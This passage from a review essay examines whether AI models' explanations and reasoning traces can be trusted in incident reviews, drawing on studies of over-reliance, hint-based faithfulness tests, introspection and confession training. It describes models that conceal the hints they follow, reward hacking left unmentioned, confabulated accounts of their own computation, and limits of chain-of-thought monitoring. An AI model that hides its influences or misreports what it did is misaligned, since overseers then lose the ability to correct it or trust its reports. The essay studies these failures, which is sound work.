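An earlier and larger experiment gives firmer evidence that explanations make people accept wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. The researchers prepared Theta's responses beforehand using ChatGPT and Perplexity, so they could control whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. Every participant saw all the combinations. The team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable analysis afterwards.

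Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People given an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their own answer and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. In an incident review, people who get a satisfying explanation may stop asking questions before anyone has checked the permissions.

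People relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. In a preliminary study of 16 people using ChatGPT, participants also treated contradictions as a warning sign. So people do read these explanations closely enough to notice some faults. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. A consistent explanation can still be false, and one as short as "I panicked and deleted the files" has no room for a contradiction that would warn the reader.

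Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations written to make wrong answers convincing. Each of the 205 participants rated their trust in 40 answers, 10 right and 30 wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, and said what each rating was based on. In about 65 per cent of cases they said they had relied on the explanation, and their average rating in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

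Knowledge of the subject therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in a way that reading the explanation did not. It was a weak safeguard, however, because even people who relied on what they knew rated wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale on average. The experiment probably exaggerates how convincing ordinary explanations are, because the researchers wanted persuasive texts and discarded those that scored lowest for trustworthiness. Participants also only rated their trust and did not have to act on the answers.

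In a small experiment reported in *LLM4Trust* (2026), however, a language model's explanations helped people. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without the explanations, which raised their accuracy by about 29 per cent and their confidence by about 25 per cent. This is consistent with the other results if the explanations mostly supported right answers, since people who follow such explanations will do better. Kim and Fan measured how people do when the explanation supports a wrong answer, and investigators can't tell in advance which kind they have been given.

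### Length, and the lack of a comparison

People also respond to features of an explanation that have little to do with its truth. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, as measured inside the model. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

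That remedy works only if a model's internal confidence is a reasonable guide to whether it is right. For exam questions, researchers can check this against the answer key. But a model might be highly confident in the words "I panicked" whatever caused the deletion, in which case matching its tone to that confidence would make the account more misleading.

Length does not always have this effect. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found almost no relation between the number of words in an argument and how far it changed people's plausibility ratings. The two findings are compatible, because this study used only short arguments about everyday situations and did not measure confidence. A brief explanation may still mislead an investigator.

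In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) varied the honesty of the explanations. They asked 99 people to imagine being a news reporter choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. The assistants were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, both now long out of date. Some responses gave no reasons, some gave an ordinary explanation, and some gave a false one because the researchers had told the model to lie about its reasoning.

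When people rated each response separately, these differences did not significantly affect how much sense the response made to them, how useful they found it or how much they trusted the assistant. Average ratings were close to 4 out of 5. When the same people ranked several responses side by side, they put the false explanations below the ordinary ones but above a bare claim that the model had thought carefully.

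Sharma and colleagues conclude that people trust all responses equally when they see them in isolation, but a non-significant result cannot establish that. They also could not verify that the ordinary explanations accurately described how the model chose its headline. People may have penalised odd or irrelevant text, which a model instructed to lie would tend to produce. The comparison is still useful, because an operator who asks an agent why it deleted the files normally gets one answer and sees no alternative account of the deletion.

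### Explanations that argue both sides

One response is to give readers the comparison, which a two-sided explanation does in a single text. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose something similar, using several models as advocates for different views. In the exam experiment, people who read the two-sided version accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. Palod and colleagues compare the idea to peer review, where referees list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them.

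The case against an answer may be weak, though. R1 had solved the integral correctly, and V3's reasons for doubt were a list of mistakes that someone could make on such a problem: treating the function as odd, getting a sign wrong, forgetting a factor of one half. V3 didn't identify any of these mistakes in the answer. Someone could write a list like this for nearly any answer, and it may work simply by making people more cautious. Caution would explain why people accepted fewer wrong answers, but not why they also accepted more right ones. If that rise is real, readers got something useful from the arguments as well.

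Palta and colleagues found less encouraging results. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, half on social situations and half on general common sense, and used the official answer and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People read one or both arguments, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with ratings from an earlier study, in which people saw the same answers without arguments.

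Arguments for an answer raised the average rating of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered that of right answers, by 0.26 points on the social questions and 0.44 on the others. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people suspect it is less obvious than they thought. Arguments against an answer had a larger effect, reducing the rating of right answers by more than a point.

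Reading both of the language model's arguments also made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ratings of right answers fell by 0.75 points on the social questions and 0.65 on the general ones, while ratings of wrong answers hardly changed. Without any argument, people rated the right answer 1.76 points higher than the wrong one on the social questions and 1.94 points higher on the general ones. With both arguments, these gaps shrank to 0.97 and 1.46.

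The two experiments differ in what readers could judge for themselves. Most people can tell without help whether a dropped glass is likely to break, so the arguments could mainly add doubt. The exam problems were too hard for most participants, so the arguments could not lower their accuracy much. Results within the exam experiment fit this account. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, 80.0 per cent of judgments were correct without an explanation and 61.5 per cent with a two-sided one. Among those who thought they could solve the problem given more time, the figures were 47.4 and 64.0 per cent. These subgroups are smaller than the main comparison groups, so the figures are only suggestive.

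If the explanation is right, a two-sided account would help an outside reader with no other information more than an engineer who knows the system. An engineer who recognises signs that the agent followed a link might become less sure after reading a fluent argument that it misunderstood its instructions. Asking for the engineer's own assessment before showing the model's arguments would at least preserve a record of it. Buçinca and colleagues tried a similar measure, in which people decided first.

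Bo and colleagues (2025), whose work Palod and colleagues summarise, found that several interventions reduced over-reliance on language models without making people better at deciding when to rely on them. Kim and colleagues found that providing sources lowered reliance on wrong answers and raised it on right ones. In an investigation, the nearest equivalent to a source would be a reference to a particular line in the action log, which a reader can check. But a model can cite a real log line and still misstate why it acted, and a link can make an explanation more credible even if nobody opens it. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of search tools in which participants rarely clicked on the sources.

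### Right answers and reasons for acting

Like the earlier work on automation, these experiments concern how people decide whether to accept an answer or a suggestion, not how they judge why a system acted. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as the details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model arrived at it. V3's account of the integral was a good explanation in this sense because the mathematics was correct, but checking the mathematics would teach a reader nothing about R1.

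People who are good at catching wrong answers may therefore not be good at catching false accounts of a cause. A reader can check an exam answer by trying the problem or looking for a faulty step. Neither method works on an agent's statement "I panicked", and knowing about file systems does not help anyone decide whether the agent was in a state resembling panic. Expertise could still help by suggesting causes that the account leaves out. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should test experts and lay people separately, since a technical explanation that impresses a patient may be recognisable nonsense to a doctor. The main experiments in this section used online recruits, students or other non-specialists.

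None of these studies gave professional investigators an incident file to review, or measured whom people blame after reading a model's account. An experiment based on the deletion example could do both. One group of reviewers could receive the action log and the directory listing, and another the same material plus the agent's statement about panic. The experimenters would know that the agent had followed a link, so they could count how many people in each group found it. They could also ask how much of the fault lay with the agent and how much with whoever had given it permission to delete live records. If the statement made reviewers less likely to find the link, or led them to put less blame on whoever gave the permission, it would have misled the investigation, even if the reviewers said they did not believe it.

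## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons caused its behaviour

Researchers can know at least one cause of a model's answer if they plant it themselves. In the standard test, they add a hint to an exam question, check that it changed the model's answer, and see whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. The explanation is usually the reasoning trace, because these studies rarely ask the model afterwards why it answered that way. So in the deletion example, the results apply directly to the line about a leftover duplicate, but only indirectly to "I panicked".

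### One question asked twice

Suppose a researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Venus. The model works through the options and correctly chooses Jupiter. In a fresh conversation, the researcher asks again and adds that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is C. The model writes that small planets turn faster than large ones and that Mars is the smallest of the four. It answers C without mentioning the professor.

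The added sentence is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the switch. The size of Mars is a plausible reason, but the trace doesn't mention the added sentence, so the trace counts as unfaithful under this test.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this procedure to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young kept only the cases in which the answer changed and the new answer was the hinted one. Another language model then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The measure is a fraction:

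disclosure rate = switches to the hinted answer in which the trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If the planet question were one of 100, and the model switched to the hinted answer on 30 and acknowledged the hint in 12 of those, the disclosure rate would be 12 ÷ 30, or 40 per cent.

### What the fraction misses

That calculation excludes the 70 questions on which the model didn't switch to the hinted answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) found that models kept a correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, and that many models failed to mention the cue in those cases too. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since a cue that didn't change the answer may not be worth mentioning.

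Some switches also have nothing to do with the hint, because models can answer the same question differently on different attempts. If the model changed its answer at random on 9 of the 100 questions, and its new answers were spread evenly over the other three options, about 3 would match the hint. The test would count these 3 as failures to disclose a hint that had no effect.

The fraction covers only the cause that the researcher planted. A trace that mentions the professor could still be wrong about everything else that influenced the answer. How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and less than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A test that uses only wrong hints could therefore overstate how often a model acknowledges influences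 in general.

### The early tests

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they added biasing features to the prompts for reasoning tasks, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the correct option. These features changed the models' answers, but the reasoning traces did not mention them. The blog post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out the simple picture that the question leads to the trace and the trace alone leads to the answer.

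Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the model's written reasoning instead of the question. One question asked what percentage of a population own at least four televisions, if 30 per cent own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning and let the model continue. It arrived at 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent, so the written step had clearly influenced the answer.

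One test is to cut a model's written reasoning short and ask for an answer at once. If the model gives the same answer as it did with the full reasoning, the missing part probably didn't determine it. In one experiment, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions. The model could answer most of those science questions correctly without any written reasoning, which may be why the reasoning rarely changed its answers.

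Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. The models tested are now several generations old, and Young found almost no relation between a model's size and its disclosure rate.

### The 2025 study of reasoning models

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, turned to models that developers had trained to write long traces before answering. Young reports that the study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, and DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. It used six kinds of hint:

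- someone's opinion about the answer;
- an answer that the model had supposedly given before;
- a visual pattern that marked one of the options;
- an answer hidden in data attached to the question;
- computer code that appeared to show how a grader would check the answer;
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so an investigator shouldn't assume that a long trace is complete.

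Chen and colleagues also examined the effect of further training with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its final answer regardless of the reasoning it wrote. This training raised disclosure modestly, and then the improvement levelled off. In another part of the study, training led models to rely on hints more because doing so earned reward, a behaviour known as reward hacking, but the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. A likely explanation is that the training rewarded them for the right answer but not for saying where it came from.

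This last result matters for agents because developers also train them on whether they complete tasks. An agent that learned a shortcut in training may use it without mentioning it. But the study tested this with planted hints and did not examine agents that damage files.

### Whether newer models disclose more

Young's models include several from late 2025 and early 2026, and disclosed hints more often than the two that Chen tested. Their rates ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But Young also retested DeepSeek-R1, which disclosed 74.8 per cent of hints, compared with 39 per cent in Chen's study. Young suggests three reasons for the gap: the new hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Because the same model scored so differently in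 the two studies, a newer model's higher score in a different study isn't evidence of progress.

Comparisons within Young's study are safer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale disclosed more than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B disclosed more than the older QwQ-32B (68.3 against 56.3 per cent). Both pairs suggest improvement, but two pairs are limited evidence.

The results also depend heavily on the method used to judge the traces. Young used two methods on the same 10,276 cases. In one, a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the answer depended on the hint. The other first searched the trace for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as disclosure, and passed the remaining cases to three other models.

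| Kind of hint | Disclosure, single judge | Disclosure, word search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With the single judge, models seem reluctant to admit that they deferred to an expert, but with the other method they disclosed the expert's opinion more often than any other hint. Much of the difference probably comes from traces that mention the expert and then argue for the answer on other grounds. These traces count as disclosure if a mention is enough, but may not if the answer has to depend on the hint.

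The ranking of the models changes between the two methods, although Young writes that it stays stable. In the published figures, Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth. No one labelled a sample of traces by hand, which might have shown which method was more accurate. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single percentage can express.

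Newer commercial models do not all disclose the hints they follow more often. The blog post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) tested 11 models from six families. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of concealing the hints it followed, although it followed only a moderate number. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints and was in the middle of the range for concealment. How often a model follows hints is therefore a poor predictor of how often it mentions them. The 2026 results vary widely with the model and the method of judging, and they show no clear general rise in disclosure since Chen's study.

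### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

Few real prompts contain a professor's wrong opinion or a leaked answer key. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by asking each question again with the two items swapped. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that a place can't meaningfully be south of a place on another continent.

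Each argument looks reasonable by itself. A reader has to compare the two to see that the model applied a standard to one question and dropped it for the other. A reviewer who reads a single trace after an incident has nothing to compare it with.

The researchers used 4,834 pairs of questions and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on similar questions, and it had to do worse on the version whose correct answer went against that leaning. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, at 13.49 per cent. The rate was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

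The two studies use different denominators, so these figures, which look far better than Chen's for the same two models, are not directly comparable with them. Chen's rate covers only cases in which a hint changed the answer, while Arcuschin's covers every pair of questions, including the great majority on which the model had no strong leaning that its explanation could omit. A model could be unfaithful on few ordinary questions and still usually fail to mention a hint that sways it.

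Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the model is first inclined towards yes or no and then constructs an argument for that answer. They acknowledge that they have not established this order. The wording of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might change its answer. To support their own reading, they note that models often changed facts, such as a film's release date, in one direction only, so that the answer could stay the same. Measurements inside the network also suggested that some of the bias was present before the reasoning began. When they collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 per cent of the flagged pairs still met the conditions, so some of the original cases were probably due to chance.

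Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran counterfactual tests, mostly on real conversations between people and chatbots. A program looked for unexpected behaviour, and an AI agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused it. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

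This is a real counterpart to the invented example of a folder deleted because of its underscore. A programmer asked to explain Gemma's error would probably suspect its arithmetic before the names. Karvonen and colleagues switched off the models' written reasoning for their main experiments, so we can't tell from this case whether a reasoning trace would have mentioned the names. When they ran the method on reasoning models, they found some unfaithful traces in ordinary conversations.

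An investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2, so it is practical for an incident review if the reviewer can recreate the original prompt. But Karvonen and colleagues say many of the written explanations it produces are probably partly wrong or incomplete, and they rely only on the measured effects of each edit.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes a trace false

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret a model, an assumption the paper warns against. It also notes that models sometimes write a wrong step in a maths problem and still reach the right answer, correcting the mistake without writing the correction down. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer than the model did.

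Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that researchers have confused an incomplete account with a false one. A model computes with many values at once, so a few sentences have to leave most of them out. In the planet example, the professor's opinion might have made the model think about Mars first, and its mistaken belief about small planets might then have led it to C. The trace would be incomplete because it omits the professor's influence, but it would still be correct about the belief.

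To check this idea, they applied two other tests to traces that had failed the hint test. One replaced the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The other made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. By these standards, many of the traces affected the answer, more than half of them in some models. This does not show that the traces contained the cause an investigator would need to know about.

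Zaman and Srivastava also had models write many traces for each hinted question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, but below 50 per cent for the other two in that experiment. The researchers take this as a sign that the first trace was incomplete. But if each trace had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of at least one mention in 16 independent traces (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). A reviewer has only the one trace that the agent wrote before it acted, and that trace could easily omit the hint. Generating more traces also hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

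*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model might omit a hint without any tendency to hide it, because sentences in a trace generally help produce the answer, and naming the source of an idea may not. The post argues that many unfaithful traces are not purely after-the-fact rationalisations. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to investigate this by restarting the model from different points in a trace to find where the hint affects the reasoning. The influence could come from a single sentence or build up gradually as a slight bias.

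An incomplete trace can mislead an investigator almost as much as a false one. Correcting the model's belief about small planets would not stop it from deferring to the next professor. The reply still matters, because if the written steps did contribute to the answer, the trace is worth testing rather than discarding.

### When the task needs written reasoning

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that the usual hints are too easy. A model doesn't need to write about a hint that is easy to interpret, but when a hint takes several steps to work out, the model performs better if it writes those steps down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests this idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

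METR replaced multiple-choice questions with maths problems that had whole-number answers, so the models couldn't easily guess, and kept only problems that the models failed in all ten attempts without help. It then supplied 131 different clues. In one, a record of changes to some code gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. A model that answered 4,056 had almost certainly used the clue. METR also estimated how often each model could solve a clue without writing anything, to identify the clues that required written reasoning.

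Across 21,272 attempts with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard, which it calls "relaxed" faithfulness, is more generous than Chen's. A trace meets it by showing every major step, even if it never admits to using a clue. In one of METR's invented examples, the model says it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then completes the calculation that the clue contained. The trace passes because it shows the steps, but an incident reviewer would be misled about where the model got the numbers.

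METR also used another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge from the traces whether the first model had used a clue, without showing o3 the clue. It detected 99.3 per cent of the attempts that used one and correctly identified 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It did nearly as well on clues simple enough to need no written reasoning, even though the traces often failed to mention them. This is presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the working is missing.

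The blog post on 11 models supports the distinction between easy and hard hints. Models often followed simple hints without saying so, but when a hint required computation, they chose the hinted answer hardly more often than they would have without it. They also sometimes mentioned hints they could have used without writing anything.

There are two reasons for caution about METR's result. By default, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt to make the models use them. That prompt may also have made the models write about the clues more than usual. The result may also not apply to newer models, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had lower monitorability, meaning it is harder to tell from its reasoning what it is doing.

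METR's argument suggests that traces will be more useful to incident reviewers for understanding a long plan than a single careless step. An agent that spends an hour finding a password, testing it and copying files to another machine probably has to write much of this down. But deleting a folder takes one command, and an agent could decide to do it because of an underscore in the folder's name without needing to write about it. The missing explanation wouldn't look suspicious, whereas it would in a maths problem.

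### Why traces and later explanations deserve different weight

In the deletion example, the agent wrote the line about a leftover duplicate before it ran the command, so the line could have contributed to the deletion. An investigator can test this using the approach that Lanham and colleagues developed. If the original trace is available and the software can resume the run partway through, the investigator could replace the line with a note to check whether the folder is a link, then run the agent 30 times from there. If the agent now deletes the folder much less often, the line probably mattered. Editing "I panicked" wouldn't test whether panic caused the deletion, because the agent wrote it afterward. To test that, the investigator would have to change something that came before the deletion, as the developer did by removing the failing tests.

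The damage and the operator's question can also influence the later explanation. Training may shape the reasoning a model writes in its trace, but the trace can't reflect an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

Young's study suggests how much a reader can miss by looking only at a model's final answer. A word search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young describes this as suppression, but the models had only been asked to choose an option, so they had little reason to discuss the hint in their answers. They might have mentioned it far more often if Young had asked what influenced them. The comparison supports reading the trace as well as the final answer, but it doesn't measure how accurate models' explanations are when someone asks for them.

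The fact that a reasoning trace comes before an answer is only weak evidence that it caused the answer. Lanham and colleagues note that a model may settle on an answer early and write the rest of its reasoning afterwards, which leaves no strong reason to expect that reasoning to be faithful. They add that it could still be accurate, and that reasoning which does affect the answer could still mislead. A summary of the reasoning is even weaker evidence, because it may omit the line a reviewer needs, and resuming the model from it would not recreate the original run.

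The later explanation can still be useful when it suggests a testable cause that isn't in the trace. If the two conflict, the trace is normally the better guide to what the model was working from when it acted. Both can miss the cause, as in the deletion example, where the underscore appears in neither.

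## Tests of whether models can report on their own inner workings

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59, and asked the model how it had reached its answer. This let them compare the model's explanation with measurements of the calculation, whereas the hint experiments could only compare a model's explanation with its answers.

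### A sum and the model's account of it

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers broke these activations down into features, patterns of activity that tend to represent something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features contributed to the answer, 95.

Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

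To check that the last-digit feature affected the output, the researchers used a different text in which it was active, a journal citation where the model had to predict the year 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

The model gave a different account, saying it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95. But when the researchers traced the sum again in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before.

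This is an unusually clear case of confabulation because nothing had gone wrong, so the false account can't be blamed on an accusing question or on training to placate an unhappy user. A reader who checked the model's working would have found no mistake. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing in training made the two match.

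This is one example from an old model, and such maps show only part of what a network does. The method could have missed a carrying step, although the two routes it found already account for the answer.

### Putting a concept into the model

Models may sometimes be able to report on themselves, even though one gave a wrong account of how it did a sum. To test this, a researcher needs an internal state whose content is known in advance. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such states with concept injection, which plants a cause inside the network, much as the hint experiments planted one in the question.

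Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. While the model responded, Lindsey added these numbers to one layer's activations. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model first said it had noticed something and then named the concept. If the model named the concept first, the injection might have pushed it into saying "bread", and it could have inferred that a thought had been injected by reading its own words.

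Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best choice of layer and strength. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Injecting concepts did not make the models say yes more often to unrelated questions, so it was not simply making them more agreeable.

The result depended heavily on the question. When the prompt left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes 20 per cent of the time without an injection and 42 per cent with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested the model had noticed the injected concept. An operator who asks an agent "why did you do that?" gives it no more help than this vaguer question did.

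Even the successful reports included details the experiment could not confirm. In one trial, Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters into Opus 4.1. The model reasonably linked it to loudness or shouting, but added that it seemed overly intense and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify that the model had detected the injection and identified its topic, but says the rest may be embellishment.

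Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an incident review, because Lindsey asked the model whether it had intended its answer. The answer was a random word, such as "bread", that Lindsey had forced the model to give. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word. Injecting the concept after the answer had no similar effect, so the model must have been drawing on something it had computed earlier.

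At least some models can use traces of earlier processing when they judge whether an output was intended, which weakens Sarkar's argument that a model cannot explain itself because it has no access to its own processing. But the same experiment made the model accept a word it hadn't chosen and invent a reason for it, much as people did when Johansson and colleagues handed them the wrong photograph. In the bread example, the invented reason was so odd that the model backed away from it, but in another example the reason was more plausible and the model stated it confidently.

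### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment in large models whose weights are public, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. They also needed less text to detect an injection than to name the right concept.

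"Apple" and "elephant" were also the words that one experimental version of Claude Opus 4 named most often when Lindsey had injected nothing. A model that has to name a thought may default to such words when it has no better basis for an answer. In the deletion example, an agent that said "something seemed off when I ran that command" might have had some basis for saying so, but "I panicked" could still be a default answer of this kind.

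In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when models spoke as the assistant character that developers give them in later training. Lindsey found that models without this later training had no net success. The ability seems to depend on how a company trains its model, so a reviewer can't assume it carries over from one version to the next.

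All these experiments used an artificial disturbance that never occurs in training. The results could underestimate what a model can report about its ordinary processing, or reflect an ability that has little use outside the laboratory. Lindsey also used only one or a few prompts for each experiment.

### Models trained to describe what steers their choices

Researchers can also create a known cause by training it into the model. Lindsey describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained them further on a narrow task) to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. A model might learn, for instance, to treat quietness as three times as important as size when choosing a flat. When asked how much weight they gave each factor, the models answered accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training in self-description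 made them more accurate.

This is some of the best evidence that a model can name a factor that influences it. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common ideas about what matters in a flat. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain themselves by guessing in this way. The models also had no transcript of past choices to consult.

Betley and colleagues obtained a simpler result of the same kind when they trained models to make risky choices and then asked the models about their attitude to lotteries. The models described themselves as risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues found that models also described themselves this way when they had learned the risky behaviour only through a fixed addition to their activations. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the self-description draws at least partly on the model's internal state.

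Researchers disagree about how much a model's ability to predict its own behaviour depends on special access to itself. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it, and argued that models have privileged access to themselves. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and found that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than this similarity would explain.

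The reports in these studies also concern lasting tendencies. An agent might accurately describe itself as quick to remove duplicates and still be wrong about why it deleted accounts_copy in a particular case. Such a description is most useful to an investigator for suggesting a counterfactual test.

### Training a model to confess

In a more practical experiment, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own misbehaviour (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). After the model answers a user, OpenAI uses a system message to request a second output, called a confession. In it, the model must list the instructions its answer should have followed, say whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

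Training rewards the main answer for qualities including correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the main answer's reward. If the model cheats on a test and admits it, the admission raises the confession's reward without lowering the main answer's.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The average probability of a false negative, in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess, was 4.4 per cent. As worded, this is a share of all responses, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in half its responses, it would have failed to confess 8.8 per cent of its violations, and if it had done so in a fifth of them, 22 per cent.

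In another test, OpenAI used a weak model to score both the main answers and the confessions, so that both scores were easy to cheat. The main answers got worse while their scores improved. The confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100 per cent of cases where it had broken an instruction. OpenAI thinks this is because an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that a judge would accept.

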